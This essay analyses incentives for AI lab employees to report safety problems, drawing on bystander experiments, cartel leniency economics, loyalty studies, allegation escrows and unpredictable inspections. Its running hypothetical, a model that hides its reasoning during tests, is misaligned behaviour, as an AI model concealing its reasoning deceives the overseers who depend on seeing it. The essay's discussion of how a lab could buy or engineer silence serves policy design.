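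People may do better than the model because they differ in their willingness to help. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), one participant steadily lost money until another paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. When only one person could help, most did so at once. When two could help, they tended to wait several seconds, and when four could, they waited longer still. Even so, victims got help sooner in the larger groups. About 30 percent of participants never helped, so a victim with one potential helper had a substantial chance of getting no help, while the chance that all four potential helpers would never help is below 1 percent.

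Campos-Mercade's *Helping Behavior and Group Size* (2020) concludes more generally, from theory, that a larger group makes help more likely when few people are willing to help. When most are willing, help is more likely from one person alone than from a group. Few lab employees are probably willing to risk $1 million, so a report should usually be more likely if more of them know about a problem.

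Psychologists have another explanation for inaction in groups. In 1968 Darley and Latané staged a seizure and found that people were less likely to report it when they believed others could too. They attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible when others are present. Someone affected this way is not calculating that a colleague will act, and a reward would not necessarily make her feel more responsible. Campos-Mercade argues that a weaker sense of responsibility could explain why his participants helped less often in groups, but not why those who helped waited longer.

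*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the situation at a lab. One player proposed how to divide a sum of money among a group. One or two members of the group were insiders, who knew how large the sum was, and the rest were outsiders, who did not. An insider could pay to reveal the sum. When it was small, insiders stood to gain by revealing it, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. When it was large, insiders had only altruistic reasons to reveal it.

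Close to 60 percent of insiders spoke up when nobody else could, whether the sum was large or small. The share dropped to 20 percent when another insider could also speak and the motive was purely altruistic. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that both stay silent is 64 percent, compared with about 40 percent for one insider alone, so adding a second insider made the truth less likely to come out. The share did not drop when insiders had something to gain, even though each could have avoided the cost by leaving the other to speak.

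An earlier version of the study, also called *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), concludes that policymakers need not worry about free-riding as long as potential whistleblowers expect their own group to gain. This is encouraging for rewards, because reporting a dangerous model mostly benefits strangers, and a payment would give the employee a personal stake. But the experiment did not test a whistleblower reward, and it included no more than two insiders. They gained from what happened after the truth came out, and each would have gained just as much if the other had revealed it.

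A sense of purpose may also keep people from leaving things to others. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another batch, which would earn every member €0.90. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. When only their own work could earn them the bonus, 68 percent agreed, so some people in teams were leaving the task to others. In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that the extra task had no use beyond the payment, and people in larger teams then volunteered less than those in smaller ones.

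Many safety researchers strongly believe that their work is important, so they may resemble the workers who thought their ratings mattered. But those workers risked only perhaps 15 minutes of their time. They were also more likely to volunteer if they thought others would, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. At a lab where everyone expects silence, the same tendency could keep people quiet.

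### Where the model breaks down

The model treats all reports as equally good, but colleagues rarely have the same knowledge. The evaluator who ran a test may have the logs, while an engineer has only heard about it. Managers could easily trace the logs to the evaluator, so the person with the best evidence may also run the greatest risk. The engineer can report more safely but may not be able to persuade a regulator.

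Costs also differ between colleagues, which changes the results a good deal. Suppose each colleague's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, and only she knows it. The average is still 4. In equilibrium, people with low costs report and the rest wait. The chance that nobody reports is now about 20 percent with two colleagues, 12 percent with ten and 5 percent with fifty. A report is more likely in a larger team because someone there probably has almost nothing to lose, such as a contractor with no shares or someone who has already accepted a job elsewhere. A reward then needs to persuade only that person, which might take far less than the millions required for a senior evaluator. But if nobody's cost is below 2, the chance of silence stays around 20 percent in a team of any size.

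*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) drops the assumption that the cost of volunteering is fixed and considers a case in which it falls as more people volunteer.

An employee may also be unsure whether anybody else knows about the problem. An article in Behavioral Scientist explains that the standard game assumes common knowledge, meaning that all the players know about the problem, know that the others know, and so on. In the example, an employee should report whenever there is at least a 40 percent chance that nobody else will, so she should report if she thinks it at least 40 percent likely that only she has noticed the problem. A lab that restricts test results to a few people might therefore make each of them more likely to report, provided that they do not know who else has seen the results.

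An employee's decision to report also depends on whether she thinks her colleagues feel obliged to do so. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* tests the idea that people hold back when they think others feel compelled to help. According to The Psychologist's report on the study, people consider whether other bystanders know that help is necessary, and whether those bystanders know that they know it too. An engineer at a lab with a large safety team may assume that the team will report a failed test because that is its job. The safety team may assume that the executives who approved the release have already told the regulator.

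Doubt about whether the concern is real may be the most serious problem for AI. In the model, everyone is certain of the danger, so people stay silent only because they are waiting for someone else to report. Campos-Mercade describes two other reasons for inaction, which psychologists have studied for decades. Bystanders may fear looking foolish if they have misread the situation, and may take other people's inaction as a sign nothing is wrong.

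Suppose an engineer is 60 percent sure that an AI system is hiding its reasoning. Nine colleagues have seen the same outputs, and none has reported anything. If the problem were real and they behaved as the model predicts, all nine would stay silent 40 percent of the time. If it were not real, they would certainly stay silent. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to about 38 percent. Her expected benefit from reporting is then 3.8 instead of 10, which is less than the cost of 4, so she would not report even if she knew that nobody else would. Each of her colleagues may have reasoned the same way from the others' silence, including hers.

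A reward that depends on an investigator confirming the problem is worth less to the employee when she is less confident that the problem is real. At 38 percent confidence, a reward that would be worth 2 if the problem were real is worth about 0.75. That would be just enough to change her mind here, but not if she were a little less sure or had a little more to lose. An advice service like the one Beri and Baker propose might help her more, because someone who had seen similar cases could help her judge the evidence before she risked anything.

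## Loyalty, agreements to keep quiet and payments for silence

In a volunteer's dilemma, each employee hopes that a colleague will report, but in some teams everyone hopes that nobody will. For instance, three managers who signed a misleading summary of a safety test would all suffer if one of them told a regulator. People who have done nothing wrong may also want to keep the secret, to protect a colleague they like or a company whose shares they own. A reward gives each of them a reason to report and a reason to worry that someone else will report first.

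Economists have studied this problem mainly in cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Other evidence comes from schools, government offices and laboratory games. No study appears to have tested these findings on AI lab staff, so applying them there is an inference.

### How cartels break up

Cartel members cannot go to court to enforce an illegal agreement, so each depends on the others to keep quiet. Competition authorities exploit this through leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the fine for a company that confesses. Since 1993 the United States has offered full amnesty to the first company to come forward, and to its directors, officers and employees. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) reports that the American programme brought in more fines in 1999 than the government had imposed in the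 previous century of antitrust law. In Europe, the drug company Rhône-Poulenc received full immunity for exposing the vitamin cartels, while Hoffmann-La Roche was fined €462 million.

More convictions do not prove that leniency works. Cartels are secret, so a rise in cases could also mean that companies are forming more of them, as Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek point out.

Aubert and colleagues use a model to show when leniency should break a cartel. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year in a cartel and would each earn $6 million if they competed. A company that secretly undercut its partner would earn $14 million for one year, but the cartel would then collapse for good. Each year, the authority has a 10 percent chance of discovering the cartel and fining each company $12 million, so each company's expected fine is $1.2 million a year.

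Membership is therefore worth an extra $2.8 million a year to each company. If the companies value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, all future years of membership are worth $25.2 million. Undercutting the partner gains a company only $4 million. With full leniency, it can confess at the same time and escape the expected fine, which raises the gain to $5.2 million. Leniency alone breaks only cartels that are already close to collapse, so this one survives. To break it, the authority would have to pay the company a reward of at least $20 million.

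Paying employees is far cheaper. Suppose ten people at each company know about the cartel, and each stays for only a year. If the authority offers each of them a reward of *B* million dollars, the company has to match it for all ten, every year, to keep the secret. The cartel then falls apart when:

9 × (2.8 − 10*B*) < 4

The left side is the value of future membership after paying for silence, and the right side is the gain from undercutting the partner. A reward of about $240,000 is enough, provided the authority can protect employees from retaliation. South Korea already pays individual informants in cartel cases (Stephan, 2014, *Is the Korean Innovation of Individual Informant Rewards a Viable Cartel Detection*).

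Experiments also suggest that rewards do more than leniency. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had pairs of participants play competing companies that repeatedly set prices and could illegally discuss them first. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because participants were willing to pay a fine to punish a partner who had cheated. Leniency prevented more cartels but made those that still formed more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, they reported cartels systematically, and prices fell.

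These participants met the same partner repeatedly, whereas *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007) studied leniency in a market game that people played only once. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) argue that a one-shot game probably overstates the benefits of leniency, because players don't have to worry about damaging future cooperation. AI researchers do have to worry about it, because they may work with the same people for years, at one lab or another.

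Group size matters too. *Whistleblowing and competition* (Ioannidis, 2025) describes an experiment by Hamaguchi and colleagues in which cartels of seven companies were harder to sustain under leniency than cartels of two.

*Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a review of this research, suggests that its lessons also apply to other crimes committed by groups, such as financial fraud and corruption. The closest parallel at an AI lab would be a small group that had falsified test results. Each member could incriminate the others, so each would want to confess first. But leniency gives no incentive to an engineer who only knows about the falsification, because she faces no penalty that an authority could waive. Most people who know about a safety problem are probably in her position, so the authority would need to offer them protection or money.

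### What silence costs the employer

Suppose 20 employees know that their lab concealed a failed safety test, and each could expect to gain $300,000 by reporting it. The lab must make silence worth at least $300,000 to each of them, or $6 million in total. The government can offer much less. Aubert and colleagues point out that even if it pays only the first person to report, the company has to match the reward for everyone who knows, because any of them could be first.

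The lab also has to worry about variation among its staff. If it pays nothing for silence and the reward tempts only one employee in 20, a large group will still probably include somebody who takes it. The table assumes that each person decides independently.

| Employees who know | Cost of matching a $300,000 gain for all | Chance that the reward tempts at least one, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5 million | 23% |
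| 10 | $3 million | 40% |
| 20 | $6 million | 64% |
| 50 | $15 million | 92% |

Whether the lab would pay for silence depends on how much it would lose if the facts came out. If the only loss would be a $1 million penalty, and there is a 10 percent chance that the facts will come out anyway, silence saves the lab $900,000 on average. It would pay 20 employees no more than $45,000 each. If exposure would also delay a release and cost the lab $50 million in revenue, the lab could pay each of them more than $2 million.

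An open bribe would be risky because the recipient could report it too. In Aubert and colleagues' model, the cheapest way to keep long-term employees quiet is a regular bonus that ends if they report. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent bonus of about $14,300 a year is worth $300,000 today. Paying it to all 20 employees would cost about $286,000 a year.

The bonus works only on people who expect to keep receiving it. Someone about to leave has no future bonuses to lose, so the company would need to pay her the full $300,000 when she left. A company with a secret therefore has a reason to keep the employees who know it, and to find another way to pressure those who leave, such as OpenAI's former threat to cancel equity that departing staff had already earned.

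### How equity keeps people quiet

Unvested equity resembles the bonus in the model, because an employee continues to receive shares only while she keeps her job. The lab grants the shares to recruit and retain staff, but they also discourage reporting at no extra cost, even if the lab never mentions silence or intends to buy it. Aubert and colleagues do not discuss equity, so this comparison is an inference from their model.

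The possible loss of unvested shares could easily have a larger effect than a reward. The evaluator in the earlier example, with $2 million in unvested shares, could expect to lose $1 million by reporting. A reward worth $300,000 would still leave her $700,000 worse off than staying silent. If all 20 employees were in her position, the lab would not have to pay for their silence. For each of them to gain $300,000 from reporting, the reward would have to be worth $1.3 million, which would require an award of $6.5 million at a 20 percent chance of payment.

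This hold weakens as shares vest. Suppose the evaluator's $2 million vests in equal parts over four years. After three years she has only $500,000 left to lose, and her expected loss from reporting falls to $250,000. The same $300,000 reward now leaves her slightly better off, ignoring the damage to her career. Rewards should therefore most affect long-serving staff who have not received new shares. The lab could restore its hold by granting them more shares, and it would be hard to prove that it did so to keep them quiet.

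Even vested shares can discourage an employee from reporting a problem, because a scandal may reduce their value. If the share price fell by 10 percent, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000. Nineteen colleagues with the same holdings would lose a total of $3.8 million, which gives them a financial reason to talk her out of reporting. She may also feel that she has no right to make them poorer. However, an employee who plans to keep her shares for years has some reason to want problems fixed before they cause a disaster, which could encourage her to raise them inside the company.

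A reward is a poor way to overcome these incentives if it has to be worth more than the equity of everyone who might report. The income replacement described earlier could cover unvested shares but not losses from a fall in the share price.

### How a lab could respond by telling fewer people

A lab can reduce the cost of silence by letting fewer people know the secret. If it showed the failed test to five employees instead of 20, the cost would fall from $6 million to $1.5 million. Aubert and colleagues mention restricted information as a possible side effect of rewards. They also mention a more rigid workforce, because every newcomer who learns the secret raises the cost.

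In the model described by the McCombs School of Business, managers stop telling employees about problems when rewards become very large. The calculation here suggests that the temptation to withhold information can start at much smaller rewards. For each employee it keeps uninformed, the lab saves the amount she could have gained by reporting, whether that is $30,000 or $3 million.

Managers do not know in advance which test a model will fail, so to hide a failure they would have to limit access to results before it happened. A cautious legal department might recommend this even at a lab that did not intend to conceal anything. Outsiders could not easily tell why a lab had restricted access, since labs have other good reasons for secrecy, such as preventing competitors from copying their work.

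Secrecy can also make a safety problem harder to fix. If a model hides its reasoning, the people who could find out why may be on a different team from the people who noticed. Leaving 15 engineers out of the discussion would save $4.5 million in the example, but the lab might lose more than that if fixing the model took an extra month. A lab that wants to solve its safety problems should therefore restrict information less than one that only wants to conceal them.

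Regulators could limit the damage by requiring labs to give every pre-release safety result to a minimum number of named employees. With ten people on the list, the cost of silence in the example could not fall below $3 million. Investigators could also use the list to decide whom to interview. But managers could use it to identify suspects after a leak, so the rule would need strong protection from retaliation.

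### Loyalty to colleagues

A reward can backfire if employees think it is wrong to take money for harming a colleague. The best evidence is *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin 2021), a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education at 151 schools. Inspectors who visited schools unannounced a few months earlier had found about 18 percent of staff absent, and some absentees were working a second job.

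In a confidential phone survey, Fiorin asked the employees which of their colleagues had been absent. He offered some employees money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some that the ministry might receive their reports and punish the absentees, and promised others that the ministry would never see the reports. The table gives the share of employees who reported at least one recent absence.

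| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might face punishment | 15% | 10% |
| Colleagues would not face punishment | 6% | 12% |

The reward cut reporting by about a third when a report could hurt someone, but nearly doubled it when a report was harmless. The sums were the same in both cases, so their size does not explain why the reward backfired. In later interviews, 58 percent of employees supported reporting absence without payment, while 69 percent had reservations about doing it for money. The reward reduced reporting only at schools where most staff opposed paid reports.

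Payment did not make reports less accurate. Participants were three times as likely to name colleagues whom inspectors had found absent as those they had found at work. But three-quarters of participants thought they might face problems for reporting, even though Fiorin had promised confidentiality. A colleague can guess who reported her when only a few people can observe her attendance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Butler and colleagues, who found that rewards usually increased reporting and saw little sign that money drove out moral motives. One difference is that Butler's participants reported a lawbreaking manager with whom they had only solved some puzzles, while Fiorin's reported people they worked with every day, often in small, close communities.

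A reward at an AI lab should therefore cause less offence if the penalty falls on the company rather than on the researcher who ran the test. California's SB 53 already penalises developers rather than their employees. But a lab could still blame the researcher and dismiss her, so an employee might still refuse to report a friend for money. In Fiorin's experiment, employees who were offered no reward were more than twice as likely to report when the ministry might act, so promising that a report will have no consequences could discourage reporting. Lab staff may want the problem fixed without anybody being punished, but the experiment did not test that combination.

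Loyalty can also encourage reporting. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) used a 2010 survey of US federal employees to study 2,901 people who knew of illegal or wasteful activity by another government employee. Of these, 54 percent had reported it. Respondents also rated how far they agreed that a spirit of cooperation and teamwork existed in their work unit.

The model that Bergemann and Aven fitted to the data predicts that 61 percent of the employees who agreed least would report wrongdoing by somebody in their own unit, compared with 48 percent of those who agreed most. When the wrongdoer works elsewhere, the predicted share instead rises from 42 to 59 percent. Bergemann and Aven think that members of close teams protect one another, and that these members also expect their teammates to support them if they report an outsider.

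Part of this pattern could arise because reporting a teammate damages teamwork, but the results held when Bergemann and Aven counted only whistleblowers who had stayed anonymous. They also found the same pattern in an experiment where 294 working adults read about an imaginary case and said whether they would report it.

A close-knit evaluation team at an AI lab should therefore be more willing to report executives who suppress its results, and less willing to report an evaluator who faked them. A reward would be most useful in the second case, where loyalty keeps people quiet, but Fiorin's results suggest it would also cause the most resentment there. The federal survey is also limited because it counted telling a supervisor as reporting, whereas a lab employee who goes to a regulator may feel disloyal to the entire company, including her own team.

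Some lab staff might stay silent because they fear that a scandal would help a less careful competitor. Ioannidis used a game based on Butler and colleagues' experiment to test whether competition between companies discourages reporting. In one version, three small firms earned money independently. In the other, the most successful firm gained an extra 50 percent and the other two each lost 25 percent.

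Competition had no significant effect on reporting overall. In a later version of the study, *The sound of silence*, Ioannidis reports that competition reduced whistleblowing among participants in Birmingham but not in Cambridge. He treats this difference as exploratory, so it may be due to chance. The experiment also leaves out the fear that matters most at AI labs, which is that a report could delay the lab's model while its competitors move ahead. In the experiment, a report cost the manager money but did not make the firm less likely to win.

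### Sharing doubts under a reward scheme

Protecting or paying whistleblowers might also make people at a lab trust one another less. In Wallmeier's experiment, protection seemed to reduce cooperation between managers and employees. An employee who saw her manager embezzle money and said nothing had shown loyalty, and managers were more willing to cooperate after their embezzlement went unreported. When employees had both anonymity and a guarantee against losing money, embezzlement mostly stopped. Employees then had no secrets to keep for their managers, and cooperation fell significantly.

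Some of the lost trust had therefore come from helping to hide wrongdoing, and a lab would be better off without that kind of trust. The experiment also did not measure how openly colleagues talk to one another, which matters more for safety research. An engineer with doubts about a model needs to voice them before she is sure, so that others can check them. She may hesitate if she thinks someone will save her message and later use it to claim a reward.

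Aubert and colleagues argue that rewards give people more reason to gather and keep evidence. This makes real misconduct harder to hide, but it could also make honest discussion riskier. They consider a similar problem among companies that exchange information for legitimate reasons, since an authority could mistake the records for evidence of a cartel.

The same mistake could occur at a lab. Suppose an agency pays $300,000 for proof that a lab concealed a danger, and wrongly accepts a harmless discussion as proof 10 percent of the time. Anyone who handed over that discussion would receive $30,000 on average. If 20 people took part, the lab would have to offer them $600,000 in total to remove the incentive to report it. Telling staff to stop putting their doubts in writing would be cheaper. If the agency made this mistake only 1 percent of the time, the total would fall to $60,000, and the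 lab would have much less reason to discourage discussion. Investigators who understand AI research could therefore protect frank discussion as well as catch misconduct.

The reward law could also help if it paid for evidence that managers hid or ignored a confirmed problem, but not for messages in which somebody merely wondered whether there was one. It could count written doubts in a lab's favour if the lab had investigated them promptly, which would give managers a reason to encourage and answer such messages. Nobody has tested whether these rules would keep researchers raising concerns, but a lab could get some idea by comparing how many concerns its teams recorded before and after a reward law took effect.

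## When employees will speak only together

An employee may be willing to report a danger only if others report it too. Ten engineers who suspect that a model is hiding its reasoning might all sign a joint report, but each keeps quiet because she expects to be the only one reporting.

In a volunteer's dilemma, a colleague's report gives an employee a reason to stay silent. Here it gives her a reason to speak.

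### How colleagues make one another safer

Suppose an employee who reports alone loses 9, and each of *k* employees who report together loses 9/*k*. Each employee values being heard at 4 but gets that benefit only by speaking up herself, so she gains nothing by leaving the report to others.

| People who report | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
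| 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Employees gain by speaking only if at least three of them do it. Silence is stable because anyone who broke it alone would lose 5. A joint report by all ten is stable too, since anyone who dropped out would give up a gain of 3.1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare if he doubts the other will help.

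If everyone expects silence, a reward must be worth more than 5 units to persuade the first person to speak. At $250,000 a unit, as in the earlier example, that is more than $1.25 million. If she has a 20 percent chance of being paid, the award must be more than $6.25 million. A reliable promise that two colleagues will join her would also persuade her, without any money.

She does not have to be certain that they will. If she thinks each of her nine colleagues will speak with probability *p*, independently of the others, her expected cost is:

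9 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^10) / (10*p*)

This falls to 4 when *p* is about 20 percent. In a team of three, she would need to be about 74 percent sure of each of the other two. A reward worth 1 to everyone who reports would lower the confidence needed in the team of ten from 20 to 14 percent. A modest reward can therefore persuade a team to report if its members have some faith in one another, but it doesn't change the decision of people who expect everyone else to stay silent.

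The government could also promise to compensate people only if too few come forward, paying slightly more than 5 to a lone reporter and slightly more than 0.5 to each of two. If all ten engineers believed the promise, all ten would report and the government would pay nothing. But people with baseless complaints would often report alone too, so the government would need to check a report before compensating anyone.

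*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) argues that people hesitate to be the first to report misconduct because a lone accuser's credibility is easier to attack and because she may be unsure whether what she saw was really wrong. A second complaint helps with both problems. The paper is mainly about sexual harassment at universities, but both reasons apply to AI labs. Uncertainty may matter more than credibility for an engineer who cannot tell a deceptive model from a faulty monitor.

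Having more accusers does not always make reports more credible, though. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models someone who could harm several people and would face a severe punishment if convicted. Each victim then wants to report only if others will. But an offender who has already harmed one person has more to fear from harming a second, so a real victim is less likely to have another victim to report alongside. In equilibrium, reports can be almost uninformative to a court, and offences are common. A later draft, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), traces this to courts that add up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, without deciding which.

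This problem doesn't arise when ten engineers saw the same test, because if one has something to report, the others probably do too. It could arise if one employee complained about a skipped test, another about a concealed incident and a third about a misleading summary. An agency should investigate each complaint separately rather than conclude from the number alone that the lab did something wrong.

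### Allegation escrows

An allegation escrow is a service that holds a report unseen until a set number of matching reports has arrived. An engineer writes down what she saw, attaches her evidence and deposits it. If the threshold is two, the escrow sends her report to an investigator only when a colleague deposits a matching one, so she knows she will not be the only complainant. Neither knows whether the other has made a deposit, so the investigator can also be more confident that the second did not copy the first.

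Ayres and Unkovic simulate how an escrow would change the chance of an investigation. They assume that, without one, 10 percent of victims complain openly, and a fifth of the others follow once somebody has. They then add an escrow with a threshold of two, which attracts 15 percent of the people who would have stayed silent, but also 5 percent of those who would have complained openly. The first three rows of the table come from their simulation, and the last applies the same assumptions to ten colleagues at a lab.

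| People with something to report | Chance of investigation, no escrow | Chance of investigation, escrow | Deposits that never find a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% | 86% |
| 4 | 34% | 41% | 64% |
| 10 | 65% | 81% | 26% |

An escrow helps most when many people know the same thing, as they often do at a lab. Raising the threshold to three would reduce the chance of an investigation in the last row to 70 percent and leave 63 percent of deposits unmatched. Ayres and Unkovic also prefer a threshold of two.

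Ayres and Unkovic's percentages are guesses based on informal conversations with professors and students. An escrow can also do harm where people already speak up. When Ayres and Unkovic assume that 70 percent of victims would complain openly, the escrow lowers the average chance of an investigation from 94.6 to 93.8 percent.

Callisto, an American non-profit, has run such a system for survivors of sexual assault. Students at participating colleges could save a dated record, send it to the college, or let the college see it only if another student named the same perpetrator. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students sent 14 percent of completed records to their college and entered about twice as many, 30 percent, into the matching system. Fifteen percent of the records in the matching system matched that year, and 10 percent had matched since 2015.

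Callisto also reports that survivors who visited its website were six times as likely to report an assault as those who did not. People already considering a report are more likely to visit, so the website may not have caused the difference.

Callisto's later service, Callisto Vault, leaves the decision to report with the survivors. Callisto says a match lets them contact one another but does not notify the college or the police. The match rate in a two-year pilot was again 15 percent. A law firm's article, *Callisto*, gives a much lower rate, about 1 in 40 users. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things, but by either one, most users did not find a match.

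A lab escrow should produce more matches than Callisto, because ten people may have seen the same test, but the matches would be harder to identify. Callisto can compare perpetrators' names. At a lab, one engineer might write that a model hides its reasoning and another that the software monitoring the same model is faulty. If the escrow matched these reports, it would send an investigator two uncorroborated complaints, and each engineer would be as exposed as if she had reported alone. Asking depositors for the model version, the test and the date would help, but someone who understood AI would still have to compare the reports.

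A manager could also deposit a fake complaint in the escrow to find out whether a real one was waiting. The escrow could prevent this by notifying the investigator of a match instead of the depositors. A leak would be worse, because it would expose people who had not yet decided to report alone and might not yet have legal protection. Callisto encrypts its records so that even its own engineers cannot read them.

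Delay is the most serious problem if a lab is about to release a dangerous model. An engineer who deposits her evidence five days before a release may feel she has done her part, while the evidence sits unread. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors report openly at any time. The escrow could also ask each depositor to choose a date, say two days before the release, when it will contact her so she can decide whether to report alone. Investigators would also have to keep taking single reports seriously. Ayres and Unkovic worry that once an escrow exists, authorities may give less weight to anyone who comes forward without a match.

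A depositor could also lose a reward to a colleague who went straight to the SEC, because the agency would probably not treat a deposit with a private escrow as a tip. An AI reward law could solve this by dating the depositor's claim from the day of the deposit, much as the SEC backdates tips from people who first reported inside their company.

### Joint tips and shared awards

Colleagues who trust one another can report together without an escrow, as the groups who filed joint tips with the SEC did. A lawyer could do much of what an escrow does. Each engineer would sign a report on condition that two others also signed, and the lawyer would file nothing until all three had signed.

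Sharing an award can encourage people to recruit colleagues, provided that the award is not too large. Suppose the people who file split a sum worth *R* equally. In the example, each of *k* people then ends up with:

4 + (*R* − 9)/*k*

If *R* is less than 9, each new member makes the others better off, because she reduces their risk by more than she reduces their share of the money. If *R* is more than 9, she makes them worse off. An award worth more than 5 persuades one employee to report alone, so between 5 and 9 ($1.25 million to $2.25 million at $250,000 a unit) she will report alone but would still prefer that others join her. In the volunteer's dilemma, extra reporters did not reduce the risk, so under a shared award they only reduced the others' share.

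Starting the group is the hardest part. The first engineer to suggest a joint report has to reveal her intentions to a colleague who may tell a manager, and she may not know who else has seen the problem. An escrow spares her this conversation, which makes it more useful in a large lab where people on different teams hardly know one another.

A member could also betray the group for money. The False Claims Act generally rewards only the first person to file, so a member could leave the meeting and sue alone. Ayres and Unkovic point out that a whistleblower may still prefer to act with others under this law, because she may doubt that her evidence is enough and the company can sometimes sue her in return. A written agreement to share any award would make betrayal less tempting.

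Members of a group may also influence one another's memories. If ten engineers sign a single account, an investigator learns less from the tenth signature than from a colleague who described the same behaviour independently. Before the group meets, each member should therefore write down what she saw.

### Interviews with all staff

An agency could also interview everyone on a team. If an inspector meets all 20 people who worked on a model, in private and for the same length of time, managers cannot tell from the meetings who told her about a failed test. Engineers also don't have to find a regulator and arrange a secret conversation.

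*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes staff interviews as one way to check whether countries keep to an AI treaty. It argues that interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to report it, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. It also proposes regular in-person contact between staff and inspectors, which would make it harder for an employer or government to silence staff.

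Interviewing everyone would be slow but possible. The working paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. At half an hour each, one interviewer would need about 18 working days for the GPT-4 contributors and 78 for the Gemini contributors. If a release were close, she would have to start with the team that ran the tests.

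When an inspector interviews many employees, a source is hidden only among those who knew what she revealed. If only six evaluators saw the test logs, managers will suspect those six, however many other people the inspector interviewed. Companies may also coach staff or insist on sending a lawyer to each interview. The working paper suggests limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions so that staff do not reveal trade secrets, but an inspector might then never ask about the problem that matters.

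A routine round of interviews could also disqualify an entire team from rewards if an AI law copied the SEC's rule that information must be volunteered. The law should therefore let people claim rewards for what they reveal in routine interviews, at least when they raise a problem that the inspector did not know about.

### Why investigators should be hard to predict

Acting on a report can expose the person who made it. If inspectors visit a lab only when someone has complained, managers can infer from a visit that there was a complaint. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that the authority must therefore make its interventions a less reliable sign that someone has reported. According to the abstract of the published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, authorities who respond too readily to reports stop people from making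 them.

Suppose an agency oversees 100 teams at AI labs, and one employee on each of 20 teams reports a problem. If the agency inspects exactly those 20, every inspected manager knows that someone on the team reported a problem. If it instead inspects 12 of those 20 and a random 16 of the other 80, an inspected manager who assumes there was a report will be right only 43 percent of the time.

The second policy also weakens threats. A manager may warn an employee that he will punish her if inspectors ever arrive. Under the first policy, reporting raises her chance of punishment from zero to 100 percent. Under the second, reporting raises it from 20 to 60 percent, and the manager often has to either punish someone who kept quiet or fail to carry out his threat.

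Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first getting people to complain and then increasing enforcement, without changing how much an intervention reveals about whether someone complained. In the example, the agency could begin by inspecting 6 percent of the teams with a report and 2 percent of the others. A report would then raise an employee's risk by only four percentage points. Once complaints were arriving, the agency could raise both rates together. As long as the rate for teams with a report stayed three times the rate for the others, an inspected manager who suspected a report would still have a 43 percent chance of being right.

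The drawback is that the agency ignores some true reports, which is hard to accept if one of them concerns a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The agency could instead follow up all 20 reports and hide those inspections among more random ones. If it also inspected 48 of the other 80 teams, a manager of an inspected team who assumed that someone had reported would be right only 29 percent of the time, but the agency would have to do 68 inspections instead of 28. If a danger was too urgent to wait for the next routine visit, the agency would have to act at once and accept that managers might guess that someone had reported.

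An escrow with a published threshold has a similar weakness, because managers who learn that it has released a report also learn the minimum number of people who made one. The escrow could wait a random number of days before forwarding matched reports, but only when the danger is not urgent.

### What AI lab staff have said together in public

AI lab staff have spoken together in public several times, mainly to share opinions. The best-known early case is the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven of its 13 signatories gave their names, and six were anonymous. Five signatories were working at a lab at the time. The four at OpenAI all stayed anonymous, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name.

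In the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former AI lab employees wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about the risks of their systems, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns. They asked for the freedom to speak publicly until there was a better process for raising concerns. They did not reveal the non-public information.

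A far larger group signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026. They asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. All 1,134 people who had signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later, Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

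Signing this statement carried much less risk than reporting an employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's endorsement. Even so, 267 of the first day's 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

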